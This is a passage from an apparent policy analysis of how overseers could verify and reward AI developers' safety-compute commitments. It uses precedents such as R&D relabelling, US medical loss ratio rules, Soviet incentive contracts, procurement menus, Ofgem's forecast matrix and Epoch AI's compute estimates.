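The 24 percent figure can't simply be applied to AI. It comes from large manufacturing firms in one country, which stood to gain a substantial tax cut, and accountants have been defining research for longer than they have been defining safety work. The pattern of misreporting is more useful. The study found no sign that firms understated their sales to raise the ratio of research to sales. The tax office held invoices from the firms' trading partners, and managers wanted high sales because others judged them by it. Outsiders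 can likewise check an AI developer's total compute more easily than how it is split between safety and other work, so overseers should expect more trouble with the split than with the total.

Every firm in the programme had to pass a special audit, but audits alone did not stop the relabelling. The estimated cost of relabelling, including the risk of punishment, was low for small amounts and rose steeply for large ones. That fits the earlier example of a developer that relabels 0.2 units to clear a threshold.

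But the study also gives an argument for thresholds. When firms can relabel other spending as research, a threshold may produce more real research for the money than a credit on all research spending, because auditors can concentrate on the few firms that apply. This advantage would be small for an overseer with only a handful of AI developers to watch.

Relabelling also makes research look less productive than it is. If a quarter of the money went on office costs, comparing reported research spending with results will underrate what the actual research achieved. An overseer who compared reported safety compute with the number of accidents could conclude that safety research doesn't work, when much of the reported research had never taken place.

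### Real spending without better results

A company that labels its spending accurately can also meet a spending rule by spending more, without achieving what the rule's designers wanted. Since 2011, US health insurers have had to spend at least 80 percent of premiums on care in the market for individuals and small employers, and 85 percent in the market for large employers. This share is called the medical loss ratio, and an insurer that falls below the minimum refunds the difference to its customers. Congress wanted the rule to lower premiums, but Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, found that it gave insurers an incentive to let their costs rise.

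Suppose an insurer must spend at least 80 percent of its premiums on claims or refund the difference to its customers. If it collects $100 in premiums and pays $79 in claims, it refunds $1 and keeps $20. It would also keep $20 if it let claims rise to $80, for example by negotiating less hard with hospitals. Since negotiating costs money, the insurer has no reason to hold claims below 80 percent of premiums.

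In a draft of the study, Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2018) used annual data from 2005 to 2013 to compare insurers whose ratios had been low for the five years before the law with insurers that already met the standard. Claims in the first group rose almost one-for-one with the insurer's distance below the standard. The rise was 7 percent in the individual market and about 2 percent in the group market, where the estimate is imprecise. Premiums did not change. Insurers may have cut administrative spending a little, but by far less than claims rose, so relabelling administrative costs as medical costs can't explain the result.

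The extra money was not necessarily wasted. Marone told the American Economic Association that some of it had very likely lowered patients' out-of-pocket costs. The data don't show how much went on better cover and how much on higher prices. The comparison also measures only the difference between the two groups of insurers, so it would miss any effect the rule had on both. The government agency in charge cited the refunds and higher ratios as evidence of success, but the higher ratios proved only that insurers spent a larger share of their premiums on claims.

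A floor on safety compute could have the same effect. Suppose a developer must use 10 of its 100 units of compute for safety, and an engineer finds a way to run the same tests on half the compute. Switching to this method would cut the safety share to 5 percent and put the developer in breach. The developer can fill the gap with useful new research, if it has the ideas and the staff. It can also repeat old tests on larger models or keep using the old method. An honest auditor who counts chip-hours would find the developer compliant in all three cases.

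Insurers could also classify spending generously, because the rule lets them count spending on improving the quality of care alongside claims. Some included part of their overheads, such as office space and staff departments. In 2022 the federal health department narrowed the category to spending directly related to improving care. Applied to AI, that principle would count the chips that run a safety experiment and exclude a share of the headquarters' rent, but it would still count experiments from which nobody learns anything.

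### Publication in place of a test of purpose

The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could separate safety from capability research, so it proposes a rule that doesn't depend on telling them apart. Developers would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for "transparent" safety research, which could include donating compute to safety nonprofits. That leaves up to 5 percent for capability research. Developers would publish the code and results of everything they run on the safety compute, with limited exceptions, and this would replace any test of the research's purpose. Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check how they divided their compute, and the government would adjust the required percentages as it measured how fast AI capabilities were growing.

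The proposal tries to close a loophole in the 70 percent floor. A developer could sell compute to an outside company that uses it to generate training data and sells the data back. That compute would be recorded as serving a customer. Developers would therefore agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside companies or train on their customers' data.

Publishing the research done on safety compute is supposed to discourage developers from using that compute for capability research. A developer that did so would pay the full cost of the chips and share the results with all its competitors, so it would do better to use the compute for safety. Anyone could also spot a flagrant violation by reading the published research.

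The argument about cost is weaker than it looks, because once the floor applies, the developer has to use those chips for something. It will therefore choose whichever published work is worth more to it, regardless of what the chips cost. Suppose a capability result would be worth $15 million to a developer if it stayed secret and $4 million once rivals have it too, while a safety result is worth $1 million. The developer would still choose capability research. Publication deters it only if the rivals' gains hurt it enough to bring the $4 million below $1 million. That is most likely for a developer in the lead, since one that is catching up would reveal little that its rivals don't already know.

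The proposal allows for such failures by starting with a floor of about 5 percent, low enough that little would be lost if all of it went to capability research. The government would adjust the publication rules until the compute seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress, and only then raise the floor to something like 25 percent. The earlier estimate for Anthropic was about 4 percent of all compute, so the first step might require little new work. It would still show how much of the existing work a developer was willing to publish.

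The organisation concedes that too much transparency could make the research less useful. If everything were public, a developer might keep its best code and methods out of its safety experiments and test older or simpler systems instead, so the findings might not apply to its most advanced models. The proposal therefore lets developers withhold some code under exceptions agreed in advance, for example where it would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors for further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure any capability progress was published.

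These exceptions bring back part of the problem that publication was meant to remove, because an auditor must be able to recognise capability progress to decide whether a redacted passage contains it. Reviewing only the disputed passages is easier than classifying every job, but most disputes will be about the work that is hardest to classify.

The publication rule also suits some of the five hard cases better than others. A developer can publish an interpretability study but not the records of a monitoring system that reads customers' conversations, and publishing detailed security research would help attackers. Unless auditors approved wide redactions, the monitoring and security work wouldn't count toward the 25 percent. Instruction training could count if the developer published the method and the data, even though it would have done the training anyway. The rule is therefore better at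 excluding secret capability research than at excluding work that developers would do regardless.

Another drawback is that foreign developers can read whatever American developers publish. The AI Futures Project considers it less desirable for the United States to publish all its AI research alone than as part of an international deal, so it limits the domestic rule to safety research. This drawback matters less if foreign companies would have stolen the methods anyway.

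The organisation calls one alternative competitive with its own plan. It would let developers keep safety research secret, while auditors verified that the compute was used for safety. The auditors would also estimate how much a developer would gain from using any capability insights from that research in its main models, and the government would adjust the floor accordingly. This keeps the research relevant and avoids leaks, but it depends entirely on the auditors' judgement. Publication lets outside researchers see the work and disagree with the auditors, so it seems better to start there and keep the alternative for research too sensitive to publish.

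### When safety work also advances capability

Both versions allow for the possibility that safety research advances capabilities. To estimate the effect of its floors, the AI Futures Project assumed that using 25 percent of compute for safety would advance capabilities as much as using another 5 percent for capability research. This would double the effective amount of capability research, from 5 percent of compute to 10 percent.

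Gan examines how much such spillover matters to a regulator who must fix the shares before knowing how safety research works. In his scenario, AI advances in 18 months from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if nothing changes. The regulator wants to reduce that chance without cutting service to customers by more than a set amount. Gan considers 13 possibilities for how safety research works, which differ in things such as how productive it is, whether its findings still apply to stronger models, and whether it also advances capability. For each, he calculates the regret, which is how many percentage points higher the chance of catastrophe is under the fixed shares than under the shares an informed regulator would have chosen.

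In the ten cases without spillover, the regret is at most 0.15 points when customers may lose up to 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over those 18 months, and at most 0.28 points across all the limits he tried. With spillover, the worst regret at the 11.5 percent limit is 5.90 points if customers can use all the compute that capability research no longer needs at the end of the period, and 4.86 points if they can use none of it. If they can use all of it, knowing in advance whether safety work advances capability would reduce the worst regret to zero, but knowing whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. When he varied the model's other assumptions in 12 ways, the regret from not knowing productivity and the other features never exceeded 1.13 points, while the regret from spillover ranged from 7.2 to 10.7 points.

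In this model, safety work that also advances capability delays progress less and costs customers less, so the regulator could have demanded more of it within the same limits. The regret measures that missed safety work. It doesn't include the danger of capability research disguised as safety work, which Gan's regulator would see.

The figures also depend on invented hazard functions and a model with only one regulated developer, which uses a deadline to represent that developer's rivals. The model assumes that total compute grows at a fixed rate whatever the rules are. Its informed regulator chooses from the same limited set of constant shares as the uninformed one, so the true loss from ignorance could be larger. Gan also compares perfect, free knowledge of spillover with no knowledge, whereas a real auditor would have to pay for a rough estimate. The result gives auditors a reason to ask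 whether safety work also makes models more capable, even when they agree that it is safety work, but it does not reliably estimate how much the answer is worth.

### What a spending promise can achieve

Even an accurate total for safety spending measures only what a developer puts in. How much safer its models become also depends on what the researchers choose to study, how well they study it, and whether anyone acts on the findings. In Gan's scenario, doubling safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 percent speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth, because the scenario assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and that the rest has diminishing returns. Even without those assumptions, few people would expect safety to increase in proportion to compute.

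The timing of safety spending also affects the risk. One of Gan's rules gives safety a constant 14.8 percent of compute and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. Another, at the same cost to customers, gives safety 25.8 percent early on and 5 percent later. It lowers the chance to 52.1 percent because early findings reduce the danger for longer. A promise to keep safety at 10 percent of compute in every quarter would rule out the second pattern.

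A spending rule also does not reward a developer for choosing a safer design. The AI Futures Project gives the example of an algorithm that is safer but ten times less efficient. A developer that used it would sacrifice a lot of efficiency but might report no extra safety compute. For this reason, the organisation regards compute shares as imperfect proxies for risk. It would ideally limit the risk itself, for example to roughly 1 percent a month, and have independent assessors estimate the risk for each company.

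Measuring risk is also difficult, because assessors would have to estimate the risk of an event that has never happened, and companies would press them for a low estimate. A government could also use such a vague standard to punish a company it disliked, which is harder with a required percentage of chip-hours that applies to every company. The AI Futures Project admits that even a well-run system would mainly reward low risk in the near term. Such a system might do little for research whose benefits come years later.

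A promise of inputs such as compute is most useful for safety research whose results are hard to measure. Nobody can yet measure how many accidents an interpretability team will prevent, but an overseer can check whether the team had the chips it was promised. A spending target adds little when the overseer can test the result directly. For example, an overseer would learn more about a monitoring system by planting forbidden actions among an agent's tasks and counting how many the system catches than by asking how much compute the system used.

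## Contracts that reward an honest forecast

An overseer who can't check what a developer knows can offer payment terms under which the developer earns the most by reporting what it really expects. Soviet planners and British utility regulators have tried this. The mathematics is sound, but it applies only under conditions that are hard to meet for AI.

### A bonus tied to the developer's own target

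A factory manager who earns a bonus for beating a target has a reason to persuade the planners that the factory can't produce much. In 1971 the Soviet Union began to introduce a different formula, which Weitzman (1976) analysed in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*. The planners first propose a tentative target. The factory then sets its own target, and its bonus rises by β for each unit it adds to the tentative one. After production, it receives α for each unit above its own target and loses γ for each unit short. The scheme works only if α < β < γ.

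Suppose an overseer applies this to safety compute, with α at $1 million, β at $2 million and γ at $4 million. The tentative target is 8 units, and the developer knows it can deliver 10.

| Forecast | Bonus for the forecast | Adjustment once it delivers 10 units | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 units | $0 | +$2 million | $2 million |
| 10 units | $4 million | $0 | $4 million |
| 12 units | $8 million | −$8 million | $0 |

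Each unit of understatement costs the developer $1 million, because the developer earns α instead of β on that unit. Each unit of overstatement costs it $2 million, the difference between γ and β. The overseer doesn't need to guess the developer's capacity correctly. A tentative target of 6 would add $4 million to every total, so 10 would still be the best forecast.

The overseer could get the same 10 units by paying $2 million for each one delivered, without asking for a forecast. Weitzman's planners needed forecasts because other factories depended on each factory's output. An AI overseer might need one to hire enough auditors, or to set a growth allowance for the coming year.

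### When the developer is unsure

Chips arrive late and projects fail, so a developer rarely knows exactly what it will deliver. Let *p* be the probability that it falls short of its forecast. If it raises the forecast slightly, it gains β − α per unit when it still delivers enough, and loses γ − β per unit when it doesn't. It does best to keep raising the forecast until the two balance:

(1 − *p*)(β − α) = *p*(γ − β), which gives *p* = (β − α)/(γ − α).

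With rates of 1, 2 and 4, *p* is one third. If delivery is equally likely to fall anywhere between 7 and 13 units, the developer forecasts 9 and expects to earn $2 million. Forecasting 8 or 10 would lower that to $1.75 million. The overseer should therefore read a forecast of 9 as the amount the developer has a two-in-three chance of reaching, which is below the 10 units it expects to deliver on average. Lowering γ to 3 would make *p* one half, and the developer would then forecast 10. The Soviet rules required γ to be at least 30 percent above β, and α at least 30 percent below it. If both differ from β by the same percentage, *p* is again one half.

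A cautious developer gives a lower forecast to reduce the risk of a large deduction. An overseer who doesn't know how cautious the developer is can conclude only that the chance of a shortfall is at most one third. Snowberger's *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (1977), a comment on Weitzman's article, extended the analysis to cautious firms, firms with several objectives, and planners who adjust later targets to past results.

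So far we have treated the developer's capacity as a fact it reports, but the developer largely chooses how much compute to spend on safety. In the earlier ratchet example, it used 5 units and could add up to 4 more, each displacing $6 million of other work. Under rates of $1 million, $2 million and $4 million, it would honestly forecast 5 units and add none. If the overseer multiplied all three rates by four, the developer would forecast and deliver 9 units, since each extra unit would earn $8 million. Raising the rates in proportion can therefore increase the safety compute delivered while keeping the forecast honest, because honesty depends on the ratios between the rates.

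A developer that can decline the contract also needs a base payment. With a tentative target of 8 units, a developer that forecasts and delivers 9 earns $8 million but gives up other work worth $24 million. It would join only if the overseer added a base payment of at least $16 million.

Weitzman called the scheme a clever innovation but could not yet tell how well it worked. He had seen reports that some enterprises struggled to understand it and that some planners were unsure how strictly to apply it after unforeseen events. The scheme also did not remove the ratchet effect, although he expected that fixing the rates for five years would weaken it.

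### Two developers and a choice of contracts

Weitzman suggested using the same formula when a government hires a company on a cost-plus basis, for example to build a pilot reactor that will show what reactors cost. *Contract Types* (Manuel, 2014) explains that US federal contracts are commonly divided into fixed-price and cost-reimbursement types. Each type has a drawback that a choice between them can reduce.

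In a simple example, a government wants to buy a standard set of safety tests from each developer. Without any effort to reduce costs, the tests would cost Developer A $40 million and Developer B $80 million. Either could cut $10 million by spending $2.5 million worth of engineers' time, and a further $10 million by spending another $7.5 million worth. The government sees the final bill, but it can't see the effort or tell which kind of developer it is dealing with.

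Reimbursing the whole bill gives neither developer a reason to trim anything, and both gain if they can slip other expenses into it. A fixed price gives both a reason to trim the full $20 million. But the price must be at least $70 million to cover B's bill of $60 million and its $10 million of effort. A can do the work for $30 million, including effort, so it keeps a $40 million windfall.

Now let each developer choose between a fixed price of $32 million and full reimbursement.

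| | Fixed price of $32 million | Full reimbursement | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | Gains $2 million | Breaks even | Fixed price |
| Developer B | Loses $38 million | Breaks even | Reimbursement |

A reveals that its costs are low by taking the fixed price, and its windfall shrinks from $40 million to $2 million. B still has no reason to save money, because the government reimburses its costs. The government could instead pay $37.5 million plus half the bill. B would then cut its costs by $10 million and break even. But A would gain $20 million if it chose those terms, so the government would have to raise the fixed price to about $52 million to keep A from switching.

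The best offer depends on how common low-cost developers are. The table gives the government's average payment per developer, in millions of dollars.

| Offer | Half are like A | One in five is like A |
|---|---|---|
| Full reimbursement | 60.0 | 72.0 |
| Fixed price of 70 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Choice of fixed price of 32 or full reimbursement | 56.0 | 70.4 |
| Choice of fixed price of 52, or 37.5 plus half the bill | 62.3 | 68.4 |

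Laffont and Tirole worked out the general version of this problem in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986). As Laffont and Tirole (1988) summarised it, a regulator that can observe costs faces a trade-off between getting the firm to reveal its information and getting it to produce efficiently. Under each of the best contracts, the regulator and the firm split any cost overrun in a fixed proportion, and the firm reveals its information by choosing among these contracts.

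A full menu of such contracts is complicated, so economists have studied how much a regulator loses by offering only two. Rogerson (2003), in *Simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement and regulation*, analysed a choice between a fixed price and reimbursement. If all cost levels within the possible range are equally likely, this choice achieves at least three quarters of what the best possible menu would save compared with reimbursement alone. Chu and Sappington (2007), in *Simple Cost-Sharing Contracts*, found that it can do much worse when high costs are more likely. In one of their cases it achieved less than 20 percent of that saving, while a choice between cost sharing and reimbursement achieved more than 80 percent. The menu with cost sharing achieved over 73 percent in every setting they analysed.

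An AI overseer may also know little about a developer's preferences, such as how much it minds the effort of cutting costs. Rogerson's menu offers some protection here, because it gives the lowest expected payment under the least favourable preferences (Garrett, 2014, *Robustness of simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement*). However, in a study of payments to electricity utilities for local energy projects, Brown and Sappington (2018, *Employing Simple Cost-Sharing Policies*) found that letting the utility choose among sharing rates typically brought minimal gains. A government buying safety tests could reasonably start with one sharing rate and add a second contract only if developers' costs turned out to differ widely.

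### A matrix for electricity networks

Ofgem, the British energy regulator, sets how much each company that runs a gas or electricity network should need to spend, and the company keeps part of anything it doesn't spend. A company therefore profits if Ofgem approves an inflated forecast. *British Gas Trading Limited*, a ruling by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes Ofgem's remedy, a more elaborate menu called the Information Quality Incentive.

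Ofgem compared each company's forecast with its own estimate of efficient spending and used the ratio to set three terms. A higher forecast lowered the share of savings the company could keep. It raised the spending allowance only slightly, because Ofgem weighted the forecast at 25 percent and its own estimate at 75 percent. It also reduced an upfront reward or turned it into a penalty. The table shows part of the resulting matrix for local electricity networks, in millions of pounds per £100 million of Ofgem's estimate.

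| Actual spending | Forecast 90 | Forecast 100 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 110 | −5.1 | −4.3 | −4.1 | −4.3 |
| 120 | −11.6 | −10.3 | −9.6 | −9.3 |

In each row, the company does best if its forecast equals its actual spending. In each column, it does better by spending less, so it also has a reason to save after making the forecast. The upfront payment is essential because without it, a company that expected to spend 100 would gain 3.4 by forecasting 130 and nothing by forecasting 100.

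The rewards for accuracy are small, however. A company that spends 100 loses only 0.2 by forecasting 110. In this matrix, the share of savings a company keeps falls by half a percentage point for each point added to the forecast, so an error of *m* points costs it about 0.0025*m*², or about 0.25 for 10 points, 1 for 20 and 2.25 for 30. In Weitzman's scheme, the cost rises in proportion to the error, so a company loses a noticeable amount even for a small lie.

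An earlier matrix for gas networks gave companies an even weaker incentive to forecast accurately. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), a workshop presentation, gives the example of a company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million. The poor forecast reduced its reward of about £12 million by £0.3 million. Ofgem showed a steeper matrix that would have raised the loss to £2 million, but worried that it could severely penalise companies for small disagreements with Ofgem's own estimate.

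### Why Ofgem dropped it

All five groups of electricity companies that went through the full process in 2014 forecast spending 3.8 to 13.4 percent more than Ofgem's estimate. That alone doesn't show that they exaggerated, because Ofgem based its estimate on companies that were more efficient than average. More than halfway through the wider programme, Ofgem found that companies in several sectors had systematically forecast more than they then expected to spend. The gap may have come partly from real savings and partly from inflated forecasts. Ofgem had no similar companies outside the scheme to compare them with, so nobody can tell how much worse the forecasts would have been without it.

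The matrix rewards an honest forecast only when the regulator's estimate doesn't depend on that forecast. If Ofgem drew on companies' forecasts for its own estimate, companies had a reason to inflate them, because a higher forecast could raise the estimate. For a company that spent 100, overstating by 10 points cost about 0.25, but the company gained about 0.6 if the overstatement persuaded Ofgem to raise its estimate by 1 point.

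Ofgem then changed the terms after the companies had submitted their plans. It had intended to give no reward or penalty to a company whose forecast and spending both matched Ofgem's estimate. It later moved this break-even point to 2.9 percent above the estimate, because otherwise no company would have received a reward. A year earlier, Ofgem had rejected such a change, saying it would raise payments to every company without changing their incentives. British Gas, which pays the networks' charges, appealed. The CMA partly upheld its complaint and cut the companies' revenue by about £105 million, or less than 0.4 percent, according to *Electricity distribution*, an article by the economics consultancy Oxera.

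Ofgem concluded that the incentive had failed and planned to remove it from the next round of price controls, according to Utility Week, a trade magazine. Under the replacement, the share of savings that a company keeps depends on how confidently Ofgem can estimate its costs. In one of Ofgem's examples, it could independently estimate £600 million of a £1 billion plan but not the other £400 million. It assigned a 50 percent share to the first part and zero to the second, which gave an overall share of 30 percent. Utility Week reported that Ofgem also added rewards and penalties for the quality of business plans, capped at 2 percent of baseline spending.

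Companies still ask for more than Ofgem allows. In its most recent decisions for three sectors, Ofgem allowed 85 percent of the baseline spending they requested, up from 84 percent in the previous round, according to Oxera's *Depiction of RIIO-3 Final Determinations*. The gap could reflect inflated requests, a strict regulator, or both.

Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, used a different menu in its 2019 price review. The lower a company's forecast relative to Ofwat's estimate, the more of any saving it could keep. The menu included no upfront reward. The table uses the figures Ofgem presented, with Ofwat's estimate set at 100.

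| Actual spending | Forecast 80 | Forecast 90 | Forecast 100 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 110 | −5.0 | −5.0 | −5.0 | −6.0 | −6.5 |

Under Ofwat's menu, a company that expects to spend 90 earns more by forecasting 80 than by forecasting 90, and one that expects to spend 110 loses less by forecasting 100 or below. Ofgem therefore said that Ofwat's menu rewards ambition while its own rewards accuracy. Ofwat's terms discourage inflated forecasts, but they don't get companies to reveal what they really expect to spend. A company may also avoid forecasting low if it fears that the regulator will use the forecast to cut its allowance.

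### What could serve as payment

A network company gets most of its income under rules that Ofgem sets, so the regulator can easily reward or penalise it. An AI overseer would have to find something else that developers value.

Money is the simplest reward. A government could charge every developer a fee and refund part of it according to forecasts and results. The sums would have to be large. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses were $18.81 billion for the first nine months of 2026, so moving 1 percent of its compute to safety over that period would have redirected about $188 million. The payment could be smaller if the company valued the extra safety research, but it would have to be larger if the company would have earned more than the chips cost by using them for customers or capability research.

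Permission to do capability research costs the government nothing, and it suits the problem of inflated growth forecasts. Suppose a developer expects to have 400 units of total compute next year, and an agreement allows 0.4 units of capability research for each unit it forecasts. The allowance rises by 0.2 for each unit of actual compute above the forecast and falls by 0.8 for each unit below it. These rates have the same ratios as in the first example.

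| Forecast of total compute | Initial allowance | Correction when 400 units arrive | Final allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 units | 120 | +20 | 140 |
| 400 units | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| 500 units | 200 | −80 | 120 |

The developer now loses by overstating its growth. This is the most promising use of such a contract, because total compute is relatively easy to check. But the developer could raise its allowance by buying more chips, so the overseer would still need an upper limit. The correction must also come out of later allowances, because the developer can't undo research it has already done. If it expects to leave the agreement or merge with another company before then, the correction won't deter it.

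Developers would also value earlier release dates. Under Ofgem's first price controls of this kind, a company with a convincing plan could get its final licence terms about eight months before the others. An AI developer could earn a place at the front of the queue for a government review. The overseer should shorten only the wait, since shortening the review would trade one safety measure for another. Once a model is public, a shortfall in the promised work can affect only the next release.

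Fewer audits would be a poor reward for an honest forecast. They would save any developer some staff time, but they would also help a developer with false records avoid being caught. If developers could choose between a fee refund and fewer audits, fewer audits would appeal most to those with false records.

### Results that the contract can measure

These schemes reward a forecast by comparing it with a later result. That works for total compute, the price of a set of tests, or the amount of safety compute delivered, if someone can verify the result. It doesn't work for the capability research a developer would have done without an agreement, because there is no result to compare with the forecast, so the comparison can't make the developer reveal its original plan. The developer's choice from a menu of contracts may still show how costly a cut in that research would be.

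Relabelling defeats the contract even when the report matches the forecast exactly. In Weitzman's scheme, the developer with 10 real units of safety compute can relabel 2 units of other work, forecast 12 and report 12, earning $8 million instead of $4 million. If it honestly forecast 10 and relabelled the 2 units afterwards, it would earn only $6 million, so the contract gives it a reason to plan its relabelling in advance.

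Payment by volume also discourages efficiency, as a share floor does. Weitzman assumed that an enterprise's inputs and mix of products were fixed, but AI safety research has no fixed mix. A developer that forecast 10 units would lose $12 million if it switched to a way of running the promised tests with 7. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard treatment of the wider problem that strong rewards for measurable work draw effort away from qualities that nobody measures.

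An overseer can avoid part of the problem by asking for a forecast of results instead, such as the percentage of planted forbidden actions that a monitoring system catches. Engineers would then have no reason to waste compute. But they might tune the system to the kind of actions the overseer plants, so the overseer would have to vary them. Interpretability research has no comparable measure, so the overseer may have to pay for compute at a modest rate and have experts judge the research separately.

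The overseer also needs a rough independent estimate of what is feasible, if only to avoid paying far too much. Ofgem could compare 14 local electricity networks that did similar work. It proposed that a cost would be suitable for an allowance set in advance if past spending predicted it, other companies' costs were comparable, or outside evidence supported it. Chip rental prices and salaries might meet such a test, but the cost of learning how to control a new kind of model would not. An overseer would do better to reimburse much of that work and audit the bills.

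Finally, the ratchet effect applies to forecasts as well as results, so the developer must believe that this year's forecast won't become next year's minimum. The overseer could publish the rates for several years and base later minimums on industry-wide evidence. Using industry-wide evidence is harder with a handful of AI developers than with 14 networks, because each developer's own figures make up a large part of it.

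### When rivals are racing

Competition can raise the payment a developer requires. If one unit of capability research is normally worth $6 million to it, but $12 million when a rival is about to overtake it, a payment of $8 million will no longer be enough for it to give the unit up. Applying the same terms to all the leading developers would lower the required payment, since none would fall behind by accepting. A national government would need an international agreement to include foreign rivals.

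*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two firms would slow down without any government involvement. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, while safety research and institutions advance at a fixed rate. When the more capable firm gets too far ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If that risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start out equal cannot sustain lasting joint restraint in equilibrium. Pacing is an equilibrium when the risk is high, and unconditional racing no longer is. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are possible, so two firms may race even if each would prefer to slow down.

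In one of their numerical examples, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3448 by racing against a rival that always races, and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. A payment worth about 1.5 percent of the leader's expected profits would cover the difference. The parameters are illustrative, so this isn't an estimate for real companies, but it suggests that a modest payment can change a firm's choice when the firm is close to indifferent.

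Their main model has no private information, because each firm sees the other's capabilities immediately. In an extension, a firm's latest capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time until it deploys them. When risk is intermediate and stays below a certain ceiling, firms can sustain pacing only if this delay is short enough. Applying their formula to a constant risk, with the parameters of the same example, shows that cutting the risk from 0.9 to 0.6 shortens the longest tolerable delay by about 86 percent. The result supports prompt disclosure but doesn't show how to obtain honest disclosure, because in their model deployment always reveals the true capability and neither firm files a report that it could falsify.

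Koh and Sanguanmoo's proposed speed limit does deal with private information. In their model, the firm may learn more than the regulator about a technology's dangers and care less about the harm. The regulator can set the cap using only its own information, and the worst-case guarantee holds whatever the firm knows. If the firm learns bad news and slows down voluntarily, society does at least as well as the guarantee. The rule constrains or charges the firm according to how far it scales up, so no forecast is needed. A regulator with good evidence about what developers are likely to know might still do better on average with a menu of contracts, since the cap is designed for the worst case.

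In Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, nobody knows how productive safety research is, including developers. Gan examines whether a regulator can keep the risk of catastrophe below a monthly ceiling while delaying AI development by no more than a year. In his scenario, the regulator can do this only if productivity is at least 57 percent of the value he fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments. Contracts could reward a developer for reporting its best guess of this productivity, but they can't make the guess accurate, and the overseer might wait years for a result to compare it with.

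## Checking compute against outside evidence

An overseer can check some of a developer's compute figures against outside evidence. The number of chips the developer owns or rents is the easiest to check, because chipmakers and cloud companies keep their own records. It is harder to check how many chip-hours were available after installation delays and repairs, and harder still to check how many the developer used. The kind of work the chips did, such as training a model or serving customers, is even harder to check. The purpose of that work, which decides whether it counts as safety research, is the hardest.

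An error at one stage carries over to the next. An overseer who misses a tenth of the chips won't find the jobs that ran on them, however good the records for the rest are.

### How outsiders estimate the total

OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert that into a chip count. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent chance that the figure covers only the computing equipment rather than the whole facility, including cooling. It then assumes that OpenAI's chips match the mix Nvidia was selling, allowing up to about two quarters for installation. Dividing the power by what each type of chip needs gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents.

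As a cross-check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by rental prices and got 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate was 384,000 based on power and 506,000 based on spending. The power figure is OpenAI's own, so the estimate is only partly independent of the company. But a developer that wanted to mislead outsiders would need to keep its false power figure consistent with its bills.

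Epoch AI's estimates for five developers rest on evidence of very different quality.

| Developer | Millions of H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90 percent range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Power capacity disclosed by OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Power capacity from an OpenAI memo to investors |
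| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | SpaceX's statements about its data centres |

The range is narrowest for SpaceXAI, whose parent company sells shares to the public and has published chip counts for its main sites. It is much wider for Google DeepMind, which could plausibly use anything from a third to two thirds of Google's AI compute. Anthropic's figure comes from a rival, which put Anthropic's power capacity at about three quarters of its own. But Anthropic reportedly spent 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Growth late in the year, cheaper chips or different accounting could each explain the difference between the two ratios.

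An overseer could use estimates this rough to catch a developer that reported half its real total, but not one that left out a tenth of its chips. The estimates also differ partly because of how they define a developer's compute. Anthropic pays for the compute that cloud companies use to sell access to Claude, while OpenAI did not pay for the compute Microsoft used to sell access to OpenAI's models. Counting such compute may change the estimates by 10 to 25 percent, so an overseer needs one rule for every developer.

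Outsiders know less about how compute is divided. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers, but this estimate relies on reported figures. The estimates of total compute cover available chips, and Epoch AI does not model how much of the time they were idle.

### The error in each kind of evidence

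Chip sales data give a good count of existing chips but are a poor guide to their location. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but identified the facilities for only 15 percent of them. The owner is often not the user, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Companies also own many chips that aren't running yet. Epoch AI estimates that about 69 percent of the chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were in operation, so a count based on sales would have overstated Google's working compute by about 45 percent.

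Cloud contracts and audited accounts identify the user, but they record spending in money, which an overseer has to convert into chip-hours. For Anthropic's compute in 2024, Epoch AI considered prices of $1.50 to $2.50 per H100-equivalent hour plausible. At those prices, $1 billion buys 400 to 667 million chip-hours. Accounts also combine items that an overseer would want to see separately, as SpaceX's prospectus does by putting cloud computing and other infrastructure on one line. As with Anthropic's accounts, the total is more reliable than outsiders' estimates based on it.

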